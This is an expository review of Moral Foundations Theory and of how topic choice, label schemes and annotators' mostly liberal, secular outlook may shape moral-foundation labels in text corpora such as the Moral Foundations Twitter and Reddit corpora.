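# Moral foundation labels in language datasets and the ideology of the people who make them

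## What moral foundations are and what it means to label text for them

Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and Joseph first set out in 2004, is a social psychology account of where moral judgments come from and why people disagree about them. According to the theory, morality is built on several separate intuitive concerns, called foundations, which every human being is prepared to acquire but which cultures and individuals weigh differently. The standard list has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity).

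Computer scientists adopted the theory because it gives them a short list of categories. In a typical project, annotators (people who attach labels to texts) read thousands of short posts and mark which foundations each post expresses. Two large collections are the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC). Researchers use the labels to train programs that detect moral language and to test language models. But the theory predicts that liberals and conservatives care about different foundations, so a mostly liberal group of annotators might apply some of the labels differently from a mostly conservative one. How much this matters depends a good deal on what question the annotators are answering.

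### Five foundations in two groups

Haidt and Joseph compared lists of virtues from many cultures with evolutionary accounts of social life, and kept the concerns that appeared in both. They therefore explain each foundation by a problem it once solved, such as protecting children for care and avoiding communicable disease for purity. Today, things very different from the original trigger can also activate a foundation. A baby seal or a cartoon character, for example, can evoke the compassion that a suffering child once did. The table below draws on *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024).

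| Foundation | Opposing vice | Virtues | Typical emotions | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Caring, kindness | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator | Individualising |
| Fairness | Cheating | Fairness, justice, trustworthiness | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Individualising |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Loyalty, patriotism, self-sacrifice | Group pride, rage at traitors | Binding |
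| Authority | Subversion | Obedience, deference | Respect, fear | Binding |
| Purity | Degradation | Temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness | Disgust | Binding |

The grouping in the last column matters most for what follows. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, called care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they tie people into groups, roles and duties. They did not think this division matched left and right everywhere. Socialist movements have at times put the group far above the individual, and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty.

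In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced the fairness foundation with two others, equality and proportionality, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Equality concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality concerns rewards that match merit or contribution. The earlier scheme used fairness to cover both the view that everyone should earn the same and the view that the hardest worker should earn the most. Across 19 countries, the two concerns correlated at only .21 on average, so a person's score on one is a weak predictor of their score on the other. The correlation ranged from about zero in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates.

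### How the questionnaires work

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ, has 30 items in two halves. In the first half, people rate how relevant considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, for instance whether someone was denied their rights. In the second half, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Both halves use a six-point scale. Averaging the items for each foundation gives five scores, which together form the person's moral profile.

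The 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, drops the relevance half, which had made the scores less consistent and which some researchers had used alone. It has 36 statements, six for each of the six foundations, and people rate on a five-point scale how well each describes them. Atari and colleagues began with 116 candidate statements and narrowed them down over successive rounds of testing, with participants from countries including the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China.

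The MFQ-2 statements that track its purity factor most closely are about chastity (a loading of .84, where 1 would be a perfect match) and admiring people who stay virgins until marriage (.79). The statement that the body is like a temple has a loading of only .21, and one about preferring natural medicines has .25. The scale therefore measures sexual restraint far better than it measures something like a vegan's feeling that meat is unclean. A person with a low score may still have some sense of the sacred or the polluted.

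### Ideology and religiosity

Graham and colleagues tested their prediction with four methods. The first study asked 1,613 adults for relevance ratings. The second asked 2,212 Americans for relevance ratings and also presented them with moral statements. The third asked 6,619 people who placed themselves on a liberal–conservative scale how much money they would need to do various repellent things, such as kicking a dog in the head (care) or renouncing their citizenship (loyalty). The answer scale ran from nothing at all to "never for any amount of money".

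The table gives the association between political identity and each foundation in the second and third studies, as standardised coefficients. A positive number means that conservatives scored higher, and a negative one means that liberals did.

| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Moral statements | Price of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −.27 | −.32 | .06 |
| Fairness | −.36 | −.43 | .07 |
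| Loyalty | .11 | .67 | .42 |
| Authority | .39 | .62 | .31 |
| Purity | .38 | .57 | .11 |

Liberals and conservatives differed in emphasis. People across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals did not, on average, call the binding concerns irrelevant. But liberals rated care and fairness well above the binding concerns, while strong conservatives weighed all five foundations about equally. The liberal lead on care and fairness also disappeared when the questions involved money. The paper's explanation is that conservatives are more reluctant to trade off any moral rule, which would have raised their scores on all five foundations. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known.

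Later studies have replicated the main finding many times. *Moral foundations and political orientation*, a meta-analysis by Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, covers those that used the MFQ. Using the newer questionnaire in 19 countries, Atari and colleagues found that care and equality were associated with the left, and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity with the right. Equality (−0.57) and authority (0.55) had the largest coefficients in magnitude, and purity (0.13) had the smallest.

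Purity seems to be more closely tied to religion than to politics. The third column of the table is the only one that accounts for how often people attend religious services, and its political coefficient for purity is only .11. The change of method may explain part of that drop, but Atari and colleagues also found a link between purity and religion. They related the six foundations to religiosity, meaning how religious people considered themselves, and purity had a coefficient of 0.75, far above authority (0.20) and loyalty (0.16). In their data, average purity scores out of five were 3.94 for Muslims, 3.21 for Christians and 2.45 for people with no religion.

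Religiosity is also distinct from conservatism. The two studies in *Religiosity and Group-Binding Moral Concerns* found that religious people scored higher on each binding foundation even after controlling for political orientation. A meta-analysis of 45 studies, *Religious moral righteousness over care*, found that religiosity is more strongly associated with loyalty, authority and purity than with care. The pattern is not always limited to the binding foundations, however. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) cites a study of Arab citizens of Israel in which religious Muslims scored higher than non-religious participants on fairness and every other foundation except care. A study of annotators that records their politics but not their religion could therefore miss the trait that matters most for purity.

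### Objections to the theory and its measures

Some of the criticism is about measurement. Psychologists check whether the items meant to capture one concern rise and fall together, and usually want a coefficient of at least .70. In the first study of 2009, the authority items reached .39, and in the second, the loyalty statements reached .24. A test of the MFQ's short form in 27 countries also found that people in different places used the items too differently for their scores to be compared. By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD* reported that the five-factor structure held up in a study of 30 societies, but Atari and colleagues object that it sorted those societies into only two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD.

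They responded by building a new instrument, which is better in most respects. Its average reliability in the 19 countries ran from .82 for purity to .90 for care. Purity is still the weak spot, because about 40% of one set of its parameters differed between countries, above the accepted limit of 25%, and they advise caution in comparing national averages. There are also doubts within countries. *Fundamentos morales, identidad política y cultura fuera de Estados Unidos*, a meta-analysis of research outside the United States, cites two papers by Davis and colleagues. One argues that the MFQ's purity scale works differently for religious and non-religious people, and the other argues that the link between politics and the foundations replicates poorly in Black samples.

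A more fundamental criticism is that the list of foundations is somewhat arbitrary. Critics said for years that it neglected equality, and others have proposed adding liberty. The theory's founders reply that they never insisted on a fixed number of foundations, only on there being more than one, and their splitting of fairness into equality and proportionality supports this. But a dataset with a single fairness label combines the two, and because equality leans left and proportionality leans right, an ideological difference in one could cancel a difference in the other.

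The evidence for dividing the foundations into individualising and binding ones is even weaker. In American data they fall into two clusters, though proportionality groups with the binding ones. In 16 of the 19 countries that Atari and colleagues examined, the foundations formed a single cluster. So the division, though reasonable for Americans, is a poor guide to annotators in Egypt or Mexico.

Van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues start from a different theory in *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, treating morality as a collection of rules for cooperating. They too found that conservatism goes with valuing deference, in samples from the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands and in an international sample recruited online. The political difference over authority, at least, does not seem to depend on accepting Haidt's account of its origins.

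The objection most relevant to labelling is about what the questionnaires measure. According to the theory, moral judgment is fast and intuitive, yet people answer the MFQ by reflecting on their own principles. Graham and colleagues conceded this about the relevance ratings, which they called "self-theories" about moral judgment, and they added the moral statements and the money questions partly to get closer to gut feeling. People's self-theories can differ greatly from their judgments. When people in Britain and America choose the worse of two specific misdeeds, liberals and conservatives rank the misdeeds in nearly the same order, although they rank the MFQ's abstract items quite differently. These tests leave out openly political topics, which may hide some disagreement. Even so, a person's moral profile seems to be an uncertain guide to what they will say about a particular case.

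### Three things a person can do with a moral sentence

Suppose someone posts this online: "They turned the old chapel into a nightclub, and it makes me sick to see a holy place defiled."

An annotator can label the sentence as expressing the writer's concern for purity without sharing that concern. Someone who plans to go dancing at the chapel can apply the label as easily as someone who was married there.

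The fourth study by Graham and colleagues relied on this ability. They counted words related to each foundation in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons, as examples of liberal and conservative preaching. To their surprise, the Unitarians used loyalty words more than twice as often (0.52% of all words against 0.22%). Four raters who did not know where the passages came from then read the most telling words in context and marked whether each passage supported or rejected the foundation. On these ratings the Baptists scored higher on loyalty, because the Unitarians had often used words like "group" and "individual" to argue for independence from the group. The raters agreed well, with a reliability of .79, but their task was easier than most annotators' because they already knew which foundation to look for. The paper also does not report their politics. Still, the study suggests that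 careful readers can distinguish what a text means from the words it contains.

An annotator's ideology could still affect the labels by affecting what the annotator notices. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, claimed that conservatives have many concerns which liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns". If that is literally true, a liberal annotator might read the chapel post as a complaint about taste and mark it as having no moral content. *Warning Bell* (2012), a later paper which Graham co-wrote, argues instead that liberals do respond to group-based morality at an implicit level and reject it only afterwards, in which case they would notice the appeal. Annotators could also make the opposite mistake and see moral content that isn't there. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had Americans fill in the questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative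 would, and liberals and conservatives both exaggerated how far apart they were. An annotator who guesses from the word "chapel" that the writer is conservative might add loyalty and authority to the label because of a stereotype.

If annotators are instead asked whether it was wrong to turn the chapel into a nightclub, they judge the act itself, and their answers depend on their own moral concerns. Surveys often ask for this judgment on a scale. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, for example, Kirgis (2025) asked models to rate short scenes, such as a girl taking the car after curfew against her father's orders, from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", and compared the ratings with those of a sample of Americans. Benchmarks such as ETHICS, which test whether a model's verdicts match human ones, also depend on judgments of right and wrong. Annotators'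 ideology and religiosity can directly affect these judgments. If a devout annotator calls the nightclub very wrong and a secular one calls it harmless, both may have understood the text perfectly well, and reading it more carefully will not settle their disagreement. How often they would disagree over real cases is less certain, because people on the left and right rank specific misdeeds similarly.

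Finally, a person can say which of two answers is better. Suppose the writer sends the same sentence to a chatbot and asks for help with a letter to the council. One answer drafts the letter and treats the loss of a holy place as a real grievance. The other points out that the building stood empty and nobody has been hurt, and suggests writing about noise instead. A rater picks one, and developers use the resulting preference data to train models. The rater's moral concerns may well affect the choice, but so may accuracy, tone, length and whether the answer did what the writer asked. A secular rater could easily prefer the first answer because it is more obliging. This makes any effect of ideology harder to predict than in a judgment of wrongness. It is also harder to find afterwards, since a record of the choice alone does not include the reason.

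A questionnaire given to the finished model can't fill the gap either. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave the MFQ to 17 models and also asked them for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. The models' scores on the foundations did not match the values their advice upheld.

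## Choosing the texts and the moral categories

The annotators of the MFTC and the MFRC marked which moral concerns each post expressed. Researchers had already chosen the posts and the labels, and those choices limit what annotators can disagree about. For example, a corpus that rarely mentions the sacred provides little evidence about how liberals and conservatives label purity.

### Seven topics and twelve subreddits

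For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues drew tweets from seven topics that they expected people to moralise about. They picked Black Lives Matter for its association with the left, All Lives Matter for its association with the right, the 2016 presidential election for its association with both, and Hurricane Sandy because it was associated with neither. The other three sets of tweets cover the #MeToo movement, the Baltimore protests over Freddie Gray's death in police custody, and tweets originally gathered for research on hate speech.

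People who write about a topic don't necessarily share the politics associated with it. The team collected the All Lives Matter tweets by hashtag, and opponents of a slogan use its hashtag too. In one tweet in the corpus, a user calls #AllLivesMatter a cop-out that dismisses oppression.

For the MFRC, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, took comments from twelve subreddits, which are Reddit's topic-based communities:

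- **US politics:** r/politics, r/conservative for the right and r/antiwork for the left.
- **Everyday moral life:** r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, r/relationship_advice, r/confession and r/nostalgia.
- **French politics:** English comments about the candidates in the 2017 presidential election, from r/europe, r/worldnews, r/neoliberal, r/geopolitics and, again, r/conservative.

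Comments in the US and everyday groups needed a Reddit score of at least 10, meaning at least 10 more upvotes than downvotes. A moral view that most readers of r/politics disliked was therefore unlikely to be included. Neither corpus includes a religious community, although purity is the foundation most closely tied to religion.

### How a similarity score chose the posts

Most posts express no moral concern, even on these topics, so a random sample would have given annotators few examples to label. Both teams used a method called distributed dictionary representation to find posts that were likely to express it.

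1. Researchers choose seed words for each concern. For purity they might choose "sacred" and "pure".
2. A word embedding assigns each word a vector (a list of numbers), so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The average of the seed words' vectors, *f*, represents the concern.
3. The average of the vectors of all the words in a post, *t*, represents the post.
4. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (*t* · *f*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*f*‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

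For each topic, Hoover and colleagues took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of their ten moral labels, plus 500 with scores near zero. Before they removed duplicates, about one tweet in eleven came from the near-zero set. Trager and colleagues filled half of each group with comments above the 95th percentile for some concern and half with comments below it. If they had scored only one concern, a comment above the threshold would have been 19 times as likely to enter the corpus as one below it. With several concerns, more comments exceed at least one threshold, so the true ratio is lower. Neither dataset's label counts measure how common moral language is on Twitter or Reddit.

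The method can also miss moral language that does not resemble the seed words. The chapel post from the previous section would probably score high for purity because it contains "holy" and "defiled". "They serve shots where my grandmother's coffin stood" expresses much the same concern, but none of its words is close to "sacred". Trager and colleagues gave their annotators a similar example, in which a sports fan expresses loyalty without using any loyalty words by promising to stand by a team whether it wins or loses 10–0. Annotators can label such posts well enough if they see them, and the MFRC should contain more of them than the MFTC because half of it comes from posts that scored lower.

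One classifier's results give some evidence of how rough the similarity score is. Hoover and colleagues trained it on similarity scores alone and measured it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the posts with a label and rarely applies the label wrongly. Its F1 was .48 for care and .24 for purity. Rare labels like purity are harder to predict with any method, but a neural network trained on the same tweets reached .41 for purity.

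The choice of words depends on judgment. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, compared three published dictionaries of moral words and found that almost 90% of the words in the newest appeared in neither of the others. One of the dictionaries assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care. Lists of seed words are shorter than these dictionaries, but whoever picks them faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

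### Which foundations appear

The table gives the number of tweets with each label in the MFTC, by majority vote. A tweet can have several labels.

| Label | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter | Baltimore | Election | Hate speech | #MeToo | Sandy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 456 | 321 | 171 | 398 | 11 | 206 | 790 |
| Harm | 735 | 1,037 | 244 | 588 | 195 | 433 | 179 |
| Fairness | 515 | 522 | 133 | 560 | 10 | 391 | 458 |
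| Cheating | 505 | 876 | 519 | 620 | 80 | 685 | 434 |
| Loyalty | 244 | 523 | 373 | 207 | 47 | 322 | 145 |
| Betrayal | 40 | 169 | 621 | 128 | 52 | 366 | 971 |
| Authority | 244 | 276 | 17 | 169 | 29 | 415 | 451 |
| Subversion | 91 | 303 | 257 | 165 | 13 | 874 | 0 |
| Purity | 81 | 108 | 40 | 409 | 6 | 173 | 93 |
| Degradation | 122 | 186 | 28 | 138 | 106 | 941 | 636 |
| Nonmoral | 1,744 | 1,583 | 3,848 | 2,502 | 4,452 | 1,618 | 895 |
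| All tweets | 4,424 | 5,257 | 5,593 | 5,358 | 4,961 | 4,891 | 4,591 |

Hoover and colleagues use degradation to illustrate how the frequency of a label varies with topic. They report it in about 2% of the All Lives Matter tweets (the counts in their table work out to 2.8%) and 14% of the Hurricane Sandy tweets. The Sandy figure looks doubtful because the same column has five times as many tweets labeled betrayal as harm, and none labeled subversion, which is odd for tweets about a destructive hurricane. Some of the counts may be in the wrong rows. But the evidence for an effect of topic doesn't depend on that column, since 19% of the #MeToo tweets are labeled degradation.

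The All Lives Matter tweets, a topic chosen for its association with the right, do not contain more of the binding foundations than the Black Lives Matter tweets. Authority appears in just over 5% of each set, while loyalty appears in 10% of the Black Lives Matter tweets and under 6% of the All Lives Matter tweets. Expressions of solidarity with the Black Lives Matter movement count as loyalty, which probably explains part of the difference.

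Purity is rarer still on Reddit. The next table shows the MFRC's totals and four of its subreddits.

| Label | Whole corpus | r/conservative (US) | r/antiwork | r/relationship_advice | r/nostalgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2,032 | 195 | 304 | 418 | 20 |
| Equality | 1,325 | 200 | 132 | 137 | 11 |
| Proportionality | 983 | 84 | 202 | 84 | 15 |
| Loyalty | 598 | 38 | 46 | 98 | 5 |
| Authority | 1,047 | 155 | 86 | 31 | 8 |
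| Purity | 323 | 45 | 29 | 56 | 9 |
| Thin morality | 2,414 | 231 | 186 | 191 | 207 |
| Nonmoral | 10,220 | 945 | 930 | 450 | 1,160 |

Only 323 of 16,123 comments (2%) have the purity label, compared with about 13% for care. This leaves few clear cases for testing whether religious and secular annotators label purity differently. How often a label appears also depends on topic. The corpus has roughly equal numbers of comments from r/relationship_advice and r/nostalgia, but 418 from the first express care, compared with 20 from the second.

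These counts also depend on the majority-vote rule. Nguyen and colleagues instead counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it, and found purity in 9.8% of Reddit comments and care in 26.5%. These figures are about five times the majority-vote count for purity and twice the count for care, which suggests that quite often someone saw purity in a comment when most of the other annotators did not.

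The number of posts varies between copies of the corpora. The MFTC officially has 35,108 tweets, but the topic sizes listed when it was introduced add up to 34,987, the number that Nguyen and colleagues used. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) used 33,858 tweets and 17,886 Reddit comments, while other researchers have used 13,995 comments. Two studies reporting results on the MFRC may therefore not have tested the same posts.

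### What the labels let annotators record

In the MFTC, each foundation has one label for its virtue and another for its vice. Hoover and colleagues separated them because a person who condemns cruelty is not necessarily expressing compassion. However, the labels do not show whether the writer approves. In the sample entry that the team gave annotators, a tweet whose writer wants to be "anarchy" is labelled subversion, although the writer is plainly in favour of it.

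The MFRC has a single label for both sides of each foundation and adds a "thin morality" label for judgments that fit none of the six, such as "John is a good man." Annotators first looked for a foundation, then for thin morality, and chose nonmoral only if they found neither. Thin morality was the most common moral label in the corpus.

MFTC annotators did not have the thin morality label. Both teams discuss the sentence "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." The concern is probably fairness if the writer is a secular liberal worried about women's rights, and purity if the writer is a conservative Christian. An MFRC annotator who knows nothing about the writer could reasonably label the sentence thin morality, but an MFTC annotator would have to guess at a foundation or mark an obviously moral sentence as nonmoral.

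Thin morality could create a different problem if, as Haidt and Graham claimed, liberals often fail to recognise binding concerns as moral. A liberal annotator might notice that the writer of a purity complaint is upset, miss the reason, and choose thin morality. The label would then wrongly indicate that the text expressed no particular foundation.

Neither corpus has a label for liberty. Researchers studying arguments over vaccination have added one, according to the review of earlier datasets in *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025). Without this label, an annotator has to fit a complaint about government coercion into another category or leave it out.

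### Equality against proportionality

The political effect of a category scheme is easiest to see in how it treats fairness. The MFTC has one label for fairness and one for cheating, while the MFRC has separate labels for equality, which people on the left endorse more on questionnaires, and proportionality, which people on the right endorse more.

Separating equality from proportionality requires judgment, and Trager and colleagues illustrated theirs by relabelling tweets from the MFTC. They changed the label of a tweet telling police officers to treat everyone equally from fairness to equality. But they changed the label from cheating to proportionality for a Black Lives Matter tweet saying that people should be upset by injustice, rather than by talk of it, and for a tweet about a police union president who denied that officers had done wrong. They also used proportionality for a call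 to win a "fair share of Wealth & Power".

This is defensible, because they define proportionality to include punishment for wrongdoing, which covers anger at officers who go unpunished. But they also give systematic racial inequality as their example of an equality violation, and many supporters of Black Lives Matter would describe the injustice they protest against that way. A classifier trained on these labels could find proportionality in many of the movement's tweets. Someone who knew only that right-leaning people score higher on proportionality in questionnaires might then mistakenly conclude that the movement leans right.

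The Reddit counts suggest that the concerns people raise in an argument can differ from the ones they endorse on a questionnaire. On r/antiwork, the subreddit chosen to represent the left, proportionality is more common than equality (202 comments against 132). On r/conservative, equality is more common (200 against 84). Perhaps people on r/antiwork complain that pay does not match effort, and people on r/conservative complain of double standards or argue against other people's claims about equality. The counts alone can't show whether these explanations are right.

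Many later users remove the distinction between equality and proportionality anyway. Nguyen and colleagues combined the two labels into fairness so that Reddit would match Twitter, and treated thin morality as no foundation. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) does the same, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the equality and proportionality items of the MFQ-2 into one fairness score. Merging the two makes comparison easier but discards the part of the scheme most likely to divide left from right.

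### Other corpora

An early dataset, from *Classification of Moral Foundations in Microblog Political Discourse* (Johnson and Goldwasser, 2018), consists of tweets by US politicians. It has 2,050 tweets on six issues, including abortion, guns and immigration, according to *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023).

The news corpus behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words weighted by foundation, differs more in its procedure. Its makers gave each annotator a foundation and an article, and asked them to highlight every passage that expressed that foundation. Nguyen and colleagues later divided the articles into sentences and counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. Each foundation appeared in 20% to 25% of the sentences, compared with 22% to 41% on Twitter under the same rule. The even spread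 in the news may come partly from the assignment, because annotators told to look for a particular foundation are more likely to find it.

*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,671 labelled posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, on topics such as animal protection, house prices and the Hangzhou Asian Games. Posts labelled purity or degradation make up 5% of the corpus but 15% of the posts about protecting animals. Cao and colleagues kept only the most significant label for each post, which discards any second concern. Hoover and colleagues advise against asking annotators for a main foundation because, when they tried it, their annotators agreed much less about which concern was dominant than about which were present. Weibo's censorship also affects the texts, since users tend to express anger about politics indirectly or not at all.

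MFTCXplain contains 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, all from existing hate speech datasets. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three labels in order of importance and highlighted the words that justified each one. Harm is common and purity very rare, as one might expect in hate speech data. The Portuguese tweets mostly concern the resignation of Jair Bolsonaro's justice minister, and almost 30% of their labelled words fall under loyalty or betrayal. Researchers comparing these languages could easily mistake a difference in topic for a difference in culture.

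### Moving a classifier from one corpus to another

If the labels meant the same thing in every corpus, a classifier trained on one corpus should work fairly well on another. Trager and colleagues tested this with BERT, a small language model often used to classify text. The table gives F1 scores, with the training corpus before the arrow and the test corpus after it.

| Foundation | MFTC → MFTC | MFRC → MFTC | MFRC → MFRC | MFTC → MFRC |
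|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .75 | .53 | .62 | .43 |
| Fairness | .82 | .35 | .58 (equality), .37 (proportionality) | .34 |
| Loyalty | .58 | .38 | .45 | .32 |
| Authority | .65 | .38 | .40 | .31 |
| Purity | .54 | .28 | .51 | .34 |

Every score falls when the classifier is tested on the corpus it wasn't trained on. The largest drop is for fairness on Twitter, from .82 to .35, even though either equality or proportionality counted as a match. The classifier trained on Reddit found only 23% of the fairness tweets. Trager and colleagues call the results encouraging, which seems reasonable for care but generous for fairness.

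Naranbat, Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, found that classifiers transferred much worse from Twitter to Reddit than from Reddit to Twitter. Those trained on Reddit scored between .30 and .46 on Twitter's moral labels, while those trained on Twitter scored only .03 to .12 on Reddit's. The Twitter-trained classifiers labeled almost everything nonmoral, but their overall F1 was still about .62 because most Reddit comments are nonmoral. Anyone who looked only at the overall F1 would have missed the problem.

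Part of this failure probably comes from how they matched the labels. They dropped purity altogether, and they dropped harm, cheating and the other vices from the Twitter data. In the MFRC, the care label also covers condemnations of harm. A classifier trained only on Twitter's virtue labels would have been unlikely to learn to label anger at cruelty as care.

Transfer between tweets and news is poor as well. Guo and colleagues found that BERT got an F1 of .22 on the MFTC when trained on the news corpus, and .13 on the news corpus when trained on the MFTC. The seed-word score did better on both, with .38 on the MFTC and .17 on the news. Its MFTC result may be inflated, since Hoover and colleagues had used the same kind of score to choose the tweets. Combining corpora helped. A version of BERT that Guo and colleagues designed to ignore differences between sources reached .43 on the MFTC after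 training on three other datasets.

None of these tests can separate the possible causes. The MFTC and the MFRC differ in platform, period, topics, post length, categories and annotators. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that the annotators' politics affected the labels. To test that, researchers need to compare how different people label the same posts.

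## Recruiting and training the annotators

Comparing how different people label the same posts is only useful if those people differ in relevant ways, and the annotators of the main moral foundation corpora mostly don't. They were students who worked with the research teams, and they leaned liberal wherever the teams report annotators' politics.

### Who labelled the posts

Hoover and colleagues list 13 annotators for the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, all undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California. Two described themselves as very liberal, five as liberal, three as slightly liberal, one as moderate, one as slightly conservative and one as conservative. The table gives their average Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

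| Foundation | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.67 | .70 |
| Fairness | 3.55 | .66 |
| Authority | 1.96 | .75 |
| Loyalty | 1.86 | .76 |
| Purity | 1.46 | .86 |

The students' scores varied most on purity, but a student one standard deviation above the average would still have scored 2.32, below the midpoint of the scale.

The team expected this skew because it had recruited from the university's student body. It gave out the questionnaires after the labelling, so it could not have used the answers to balance the group. Many tweets probably had no right-leaning annotator. If the team had picked three of the 13 annotators at random for each tweet, 58% of the tweets would have gone only to people who were moderate or left of centre.

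For the MFRC, Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates and kept five as the main annotators. They report that their annotators lean liberal in politics and moral profile and come from wealthier families than the average American, but don't give a breakdown. The number five is slightly uncertain, since their results for individual annotators cover six people.

MFTCXplain, the dataset of tweets in four languages, had five annotators, all graduate students, with an average age of 29. They too leaned liberal and came from relatively wealthy households. Trager and colleagues chose two Brazilians from different regions and racial groups for the Portuguese tweets, but had only one annotator each for English, Italian and Persian. If the Italian tweets have more degradation labels than the Persian ones, the reason could be a difference between the tweets or between the two annotators.

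Trained undergraduates also labelled transcripts of everyday speech for *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (2022). At least three of them labelled each transcript, using the MFTC's guide with thin morality added.

### Thirteen annotators or twenty-three?

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) counts 23 annotators in the MFTC data, ten more than Hoover and colleagues list, but doesn't explain the difference.

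Students other than the 13 may have labelled some of the topics. Researchers had already used the Hurricane Sandy and Baltimore labels in earlier projects, and the 13 may be only the people who later filled in the questionnaires. Alternatively, some students may have received a new identification number when they moved to a new topic. Ren and colleagues found that some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, which would fit either explanation.

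If there were only 13 students, an analysis that treats each annotator number as a separate person counts some students more than once. If there were ten more, the politics of those ten are unknown.

The average annotator in the released data labelled about 5,600 tweets, but a small number of annotators labelled most of the corpus. The averages in the table above weight every student equally, so they may not reflect the outlook of whoever assigned a typical label. Where two annotators saw none of the same tweets, a difference in how often they marked purity could be due only to the topics of the tweets each was given.

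### Selecting annotators who agree

Trager and colleagues chose the MFRC's five main annotators for their commitment to the project and for how reliably their labels matched those of others. Selecting for agreement is a sensible way to screen out people who misunderstand the categories or aren't paying attention, but it can also remove people who understand the categories and have an unusual outlook.

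Suppose that 27 trainees label 100 practice posts for purity. Twenty-three of them are secular and mark the same three posts. The other four are devout and mark those three plus the same nine others, such as a complaint about a football match on Good Friday. A devout trainee agrees with each secular trainee on 91 posts and with each other devout trainee on all 100. Averaged over the other 26 people, agreement is 98.6% for a secular trainee and 92.0% for a devout one. If the team keeps the five trainees with the highest averages, all five will be secular, even though the devout trainees are consistent with one another.

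A careless secular trainee who added nine purity labels at random would score about 90%, so the agreement score barely distinguishes a careless trainee from a devout one. Giving trainees the same posts again a few weeks later would work better, because the devout trainee would probably mark the same nine posts and the careless one would not.

It isn't clear how much this affected the MFRC. Purity is so rare on Reddit that disagreements about it would hardly change a score based on all the labels. The students were also mostly liberal to begin with, so few of them may have had unusual outlooks. Trager and colleagues do not compare the politics of the five with those of the other 22. Still, this kind of selection happens before annotators vote on the labels, so a view that it removes does not appear in the data even as a minority opinion.

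### Consistency and honest disagreement

Both the MFTC and MFRC teams wanted annotators to apply the categories consistently, but they also wanted the labels to show real differences of judgment. These aims conflict because the easiest way to make annotators consistent is to teach them all to give the same answer, which hides those differences.

MFTC annotators attended repeated training sessions. Early on, they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels afterwards. But in the coding guide, Hoover and colleagues write that training should "stop short of fabricating agreement". They argue that there is no objective standard for whether a text expresses a foundation, and that consensus is the nearest thing to one. Low agreement may therefore mean that the link between a text and a foundation is weak or holds only for some readers, and drilling annotators until they agree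 would hide this.

The guide also covers how much annotators should infer beyond what a writer states. Someone who writes that they will "MURDER" a dog because it is so cute is not expressing a concern about harm, so annotators can't take every word literally. But if they speculate too freely about what the writer meant, they may rely on their own assumptions. Hoover and colleagues therefore told annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer a writer's intent only when they had a strong case for it, hoping to limit the effect of annotators' cultural biases.

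The rule probably prevents some stereotyped guesses, but it may also keep annotators from recording concerns that only some of them notice. A religious annotator might see a concern about purity in the earlier example, "They serve shots where my grandmother's coffin stood," but leave the label off because the sentence doesn't signal it explicitly. The guide's lists of typical words, which for purity and degradation include "sacred", "pure", "dirty" and "disgusting", could have a similar effect. A student who cares little about purity can use such a list to recognise the concern in other people, which makes the group's politics matter less, but the labels may then follow the list too closely.

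MFRC annotators had two months of lectures, readings, discussions and practice, with checks on how well they agreed with one another. After labelling a comment, they also recorded whether they were very confident, somewhat confident or not confident, an option the MFTC lacked. This was useful because they did not see the post that a comment was replying to and often had to guess at the context. The rating let them infer the writer's intent while recording that the inference was a guess.

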